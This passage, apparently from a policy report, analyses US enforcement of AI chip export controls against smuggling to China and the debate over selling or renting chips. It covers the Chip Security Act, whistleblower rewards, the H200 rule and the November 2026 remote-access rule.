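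The bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. That wording largely addresses the industry's objection, but it also lets the Commerce Department choose the weakest option, such as a written statement of where the chips are. A front company would sign a false statement that its chips were in Malaysia. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill requires "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the point is sound. The 2023 inspection scheme depended on surprise, and an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

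In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December, but McGuire expected Congress to pass all three measures by the end of the year.

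### Intelligence support

American intelligence agencies have long tracked drug traffickers and nuclear smugglers. Grunewald and Fist want them to map the chip-smuggling networks, estimate how many chips are smuggled and warn BIS of shipments before they leave. BIS already has a unit that receives intelligence, but it mainly helps to review licence applications, which smugglers do not submit. The Director of National Intelligence could make export enforcement a top priority, and a joint team of analysts and BIS officers could work on it full time.

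Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025), also published by CNAS, goes further and recommends placing intelligence staff inside BIS. It says BIS and the intelligence agencies already cooperate case by case, and attributes the lack of a more permanent arrangement more to policy trade-offs within the government than to technical obstacles. BIS would also need additional secure rooms and computers cleared for secret material, which would cost money. The article adds that BIS needs more monitoring when Washington relaxes the rules, because someone must then check that the chips go only to approved buyers. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for such a partnership but did not explain how it would work.

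### Rewards for whistleblowers

Brokers, warehouse staff and salespeople often know where chips are going, and some have told journalists. Grunewald and Fist would pay them to tell the government. They base the idea on the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. That programme has paid over $2.2 billion to 444 people, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. Foreigners could claim rewards too, which is essential because most of the offences happen in places like Malaysia and Singapore. Grunewald and Fist suggest paying only for violations worth at least $1 million, so that trivial reports do not overwhelm BIS.

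They would also allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues an offender on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. Such suits already exist for fraud against the government and brought in about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered in the 2022 financial year. The Justice Department could take over a case or leave the informant to pursue it alone.

Both schemes cover their costs only if the government collects the penalties. A front company in Malaysia with a website and a rented room has little for the US government to seize, and a reward set as a share of its fine is worth nothing if the fine isn't paid. The rewards should work better against American sellers or foreign firms that still need access to American suppliers.

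Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bipartisan whistleblower bill in April 2025. It is not among the three measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill in December 2026.

### The budget of BIS

BIS staff have to read the notifications, follow up on chips that don't report, and act on the tips. In 2025 the bureau had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. In May 2024 it reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. It spent about $55 million a year on export enforcement. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the whole bureau in the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million, and Grunewald and Fist supported the request.

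Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, made a similar case to a House science subcommittee on 8 April 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*, he said that BIS's budget had shrunk when adjusted for inflation while its job had become much harder, and that no other national security spending offered a better return.

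Grunewald and Fist claim that the $122 million increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties on just 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, less than 2 per cent of their estimate for 2024. An H100 costs about $30,000, and the law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the deal, so penalties on 2,100 chips could bring in up to $126 million.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that BIS always imposes the maximum penalty and collects all of it. If the average penalty equalled the value of the chips, BIS would have to catch about 4,100 chips a year to break even. The paper's example of a large fine suggests an even lower rate. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, paid $300 million in 2023 for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, or 27 per cent of their value. At that rate, BIS would have to catch about 15,000 chips a year, more than a tenth of the estimated number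 smuggled in 2024.

Even 15,000 chips is possible, since prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants sent about that many to China in two months. But the bureau would have to win cases of that size every year, against companies that can pay, and only cases it would not have won on its old budget would count. If better enforcement deterred smugglers, there would also be fewer smuggled chips to impose fines for. The money is therefore easier to justify as a security measure than as a source of revenue. $122 million is roughly the price of the 2,400 H100s in one Malaysian deal that The Information reconstructed.

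## Whether to withhold, sell or rent AI chips to China

Inspections and tracking can protect the chip ban only if the US government wants to keep it, and the government has been relaxing it since August 2025. It first let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, and in January 2026 it allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. Nvidia and its allies argue that such sales serve American interests. Janet Egan opposes the sales and would rent computing power to China instead, because the chips' owner could then cut off China's access.

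### Egan's compute strategy

In her July 2025 report, Egan argues that export controls alone cannot preserve the American lead. They slow China, but they also show other countries that the United States can cut off their supply of chips, and some of those countries will look for another supplier. China could eventually become that supplier, since it is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a single state fund. Egan therefore wants the United States to keep training the most advanced models at home and in closely allied countries, deny its chips to China, and offer its partners enough compute for less demanding work.

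Her first of six recommendations is to enforce the China controls more strictly. She also recommends that the government support useful AI applications abroad, so that fewer countries feel they need their own frontier data centres, and use public investment funds to back American projects overseas. It would make separate arrangements with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom. Finally, it would promote privacy technology for partners who worry about control of their data, and work through international standards bodies on data-centre security.

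This strategy increases the risk of smuggling, which its first recommendation is meant to contain, because smugglers get most of their chips through friendly countries. One deal that Egan describes would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If 2 per cent of them were smuggled to China, it would gain 10,000 a year, about enough for a large training cluster by Fist and Grunewald's estimate. Egan supports the Gulf deals if they include security measures, but the two sides were still working out those measures when she wrote.

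### The case for renting

In August 2025, Egan and Lennart Heim responded to that month's H20 deal by extending the argument to China itself. They did so in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, from RAND, a large American research organisation.

They argue that once a chip has gone to China, Americans no longer know who uses it or for what. If an American cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft instead keeps the chip and rents it out over the internet, it can make customers identify themselves and look for links to the Chinese military. It can end the service at any time if it finds such a link or if relations between the two countries worsen. Customers would also find it harder to pass the compute on to others. Washington could set new terms each time a customer renews, which happens more often than the three or four years between chip purchases.

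Egan and Heim also say that renting creates two streams of revenue, since Nvidia sells the chip to the cloud company and the cloud company charges China for its use. But the cloud company pays for the chip out of China's rent, so the extra gain to American business is only the cloud company's profit, which is much smaller than a second stream. Chips rented to China from American soil would also use American electricity, and Egan's own report warns that the United States may struggle to power its data centres.

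Renting would still give China a lot, because a Chinese developer could train a model on rented chips, download it and run it in China. The provider could later end the contract but could not take the model back. Losing access would do more harm to a company that serves its users from rented chips, because it needs them every day. To stop a dangerous training run, the provider would have to notice it in time, and checking a customer's identity does not reveal what the customer is computing.

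### The case for selling

Advocates of sales rely most on an argument about Nvidia's software. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades refining CUDA, the platform developers use to program its chips, and switching is expensive for a company whose code and engineers depend on it. Selling to Chinese developers keeps them "addicted to the American technology stack", as the advocates put it, and while they stay with Nvidia, their money supports American research instead of Huawei's.

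Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a ban would lead China to develop its own chips more effectively, which would eventually weaken American leadership in AI. The mechanism is plausible, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and those orders give Huawei the revenue and experience it needs to improve.

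Egan accepts that the lock-in exists but doubts that it will last. In Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, she compares a chip to a generator. The manufacturer has no say in what the owner powers with it, and the owner can add another make or replace it. Renting compute would make the United States more like a power company, which controls the supply every day. She points out that American labs have already moved away from Nvidia. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia's chips and later shifted most of its computing to chips designed by Amazon and Google, while Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's own. Chinese labs have a political reason to switch that neither of these labs had.

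These examples show that a lab can leave CUDA, but both labs had good alternatives in large numbers, which Chinese labs do not yet have. According to Egan, DeepSeek still depended on American chips for training in 2025, even as it adapted its models to run on Chinese ones. The lock-in may therefore last some years in training, where it matters most.

Beijing's behaviour is better evidence for her view. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that the Chinese government told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Officials also reportedly told AI labs to run their finished models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to allow the H200 for advanced research. A government that rations American chips is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A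 Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) likewise concludes that H200 sales help Chinese developers in the short term but do not appear to be changing China's drive for self-reliance.

Advocates of sales can reply that American controls provoked this drive. Egan partly agrees, writing that the controls damaged Chinese trust in American suppliers. But this is a better argument against imposing the controls in 2022 than for lifting them now, because Beijing has not relaxed its policy in return for access to the H20 or the H200.

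A critic could also say that controls only delay China, which will eventually learn to make good chips. Supporters of controls can accept this, so the dispute is about how much a delay matters. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, ties the value of a delay to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls believe that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in compute before AI can build its successors without human help. They add that the country can slow its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. Huang considers self-improvement a normal step in the development of AI. If he is right, a delay of a few years achieves little, and the lost sales are harder to justify.

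A critical article in the Washington Examiner lists two further arguments for selling. One is that China would stay behind because Nvidia makes better chips for American customers. This leaves out quantity, since enough older chips can match a smaller number of new ones. The other, weaker argument is that controls have already failed because Chinese chips are as good as American ones. If that were true, Chinese companies would have little reason to pay smugglers, and nobody would be dependent on Nvidia.

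### The H200 rule of January 2026

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) is mainly about how many chips can be sold to China. In it, Egan and her colleague James Sanders analysed the new rule days after BIS issued it on 13 January. The rule lets companies apply to sell China certain chips that were previously off limits, but caps sales of each chip at half the number sold for use in the United States. President Trump added a 25 per cent import tariff on the H200 and on the MI325X, a chip made by Nvidia's rival AMD. The chips must pass through an American laboratory for testing on their way to China, which lets the government collect its share as an import tariff. The government may have chosen this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

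Egan and Sanders estimated how many chips the cap would allow:

- Nvidia had sold an estimated 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation by the end of 2025. Since the H200 came out later than the H100, they took 2 million of these to be H200s.
- They put the American share of sales at 85 per cent, because the United States has about that share of the AI computing power outside China.
- Half of 85 per cent of 2 million is 850,000 H200s.
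- AMD had sold MI325X chips equal to 97,000 H200s, and the same calculation adds about 41,000.

The total is roughly 890,000 H200-equivalents. The figure of 2 million H200s is the least reliable input, and an error of 100,000 in it would change the total by 42,500. If the government licensed every chip that the rule makes eligible, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million.

For comparison, they estimated that Chinese factories would produce 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, the average of two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 of them and 100,000 of a newer model. The average implies that a 910C has about three-quarters of the processing power of an H200, so the two forecasts are equivalent to about 230,000 and 550,000 H200s. The cap is therefore between 1.6 and 4 times forecast Chinese production.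 On either forecast, the H200 would be China's largest new source of compute.

The cap is also higher than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled over several years through the end of 2025. (The H100 and H200 have the same processing power but different memory.) Egan and Sanders note that the compute allowed under the cap would nearly equal everything OpenAI was using in late 2025, although many companies in China would share it.

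Egan and Sanders concede to the rule's supporters that the American lead will still widen if the government goes no further than this rule. The cap will hardly rise because American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips, while American compute has been growing about threefold a year. When Trump announced the policy, Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argued that the number of H200s sold would matter more than the decision to sell them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposes making this a principle, with rules that focus more on keeping America's total compute ahead than on keeping China's chips a generation behind. Egan and Sanders fear that the government will go further, since it can change the cap at any time, and the same formula applied to Blackwell chips would give China far more.

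### The safeguards in the H200 rule

Egan and Sanders call the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Exporters must certify that no military or blacklisted user will get access to the chips, but a Chinese buyer can easily pass them on. In 2024 researchers found that Huawei had probably used the company Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Location verification could reveal that a chip had moved to a military site, but not that the military was using it over the internet.

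The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba to prevent such use by screening their customers and reporting foreign ones from countries of concern. But Chinese law requires these companies to assist the military and the security services. Civilian and military buyers are also hard to tell apart. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. In CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026), Egan calls preventing military use "virtually impossible".

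Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Egan and Sanders doubt anyone can honestly certify this, because the H200 needs the same TSMC production process and packaging as the newer Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix, which has about 60 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output for 2026.

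The judgement is too sweeping in one respect. BIS can enforce the cap by counting the chips it licenses, and the laboratory can confirm what each chip is before it leaves. But BIS cannot enforce the conditions that apply after the chips arrive in China, which are the ones meant to keep the chips from the military.

### Deliveries of the H200

China has probably bought far fewer H200s than the cap allows, because Beijing restricted them too. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Egan and Sanders suggest that this vagueness suited Beijing because it kept up demand for Huawei's chips and gave China something to bargain with before a planned summit with Trump.

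Lawfare describes China as having "simultaneously approved and throttled" imports of the chips. In May, a Washington Times opinion column favouring the sales still described the trade as blocked by restrictions on both sides. Deliveries must therefore have been well short of 850,000 four months after the rule. The government had not withdrawn the policy by December, when Rhodium Group still treated an end to H200 licences as a possible future step.

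### The November 2026 rule

While US policymakers argued about chip sales, Chinese companies were already renting American chips abroad, usually from providers that no American supervised. BIS had allowed this since 2009, when it advised that providing compute over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By May 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a revised Remote Access Security Act to change the law, despite objections from industry and foreign governments, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes.

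The administration acted first, when BIS issued a rule on remote access on 16 November, days after the Megaspeed scandal broke and Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual admission from the bureau in charge of export controls.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the licence requirement. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Compute is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

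A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for research or a modest service, but far fewer than the 10,000 in a large training cluster. If it rented 700 chips at each of several sites, the rule would count any linked data centres as one, and unlinked sites are of little use for training a single large model.

The rule also covers chips already abroad, if their owner starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that did so before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". To enforce the rule, BIS and its handful of officers in Asia must track how companies use their chips from month to month, which is harder than stopping a shipment.

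A second part of the rule requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report the sales. Brazil was one of six countries Egan had singled out for closer partnership sixteen months earlier. On 23 November the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

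The rule restricts renting, but it is compatible with Egan and Heim's proposal to encourage it. They wanted American cloud companies to rent out the chips, and the rule mainly hurts providers like Megaspeed, which blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. It applies to exported chips, so it does not appear to stop an American company from renting China chips in a data centre in the United States. BIS can still license rentals abroad. The rule therefore leaves Washington free to offer supervised renting, while removing unsupervised competition.

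### The AI Overwatch Act

The industry's defenders and critics both wanted something other than the rule. Before the rule, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that sweeping restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) preferred targeted enforcement. After the rule, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) still accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS called the scandal a wake-up call for Congress.

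The main bill on sales to China is the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures meant for the annual defence bill. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, it would write the restrictions on Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, preventing the president from lifting them in a deal with Beijing. Like the Chip Security Act, it had not become law by 5 December 2026. The H200 is an older chip, so a ban on Blackwell sales would leave the January policy in place.

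### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how far two policies would preserve the American lead in compute. In the first, Trump makes a deal with China under which Chinese companies rent compute through the large American cloud companies, much as Egan and Heim proposed. In the second, the government strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives American compute as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

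| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing. Both scenarios require the government to stop smuggling and unregulated renting first.

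The table also allows a rough test of the argument about self-reliance. If Huang is entirely right, strict controls make Chinese chip production grow fast and open access keeps it slow. In that case, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict controls still give the larger lead in 2027. If policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict controls give the larger lead in every column.

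This does not settle the matter in favour of strict controls. The estimates stop in 2030, and a Chinese industry that had grown fast would keep taking customers from Nvidia after that. The table also counts rented compute as China's own, although the American companies renting it out could cut off access. If they did so in a crisis, the American lead under the renting policy could grow immediately, though Chinese companies would keep any models they had already trained and taken home.
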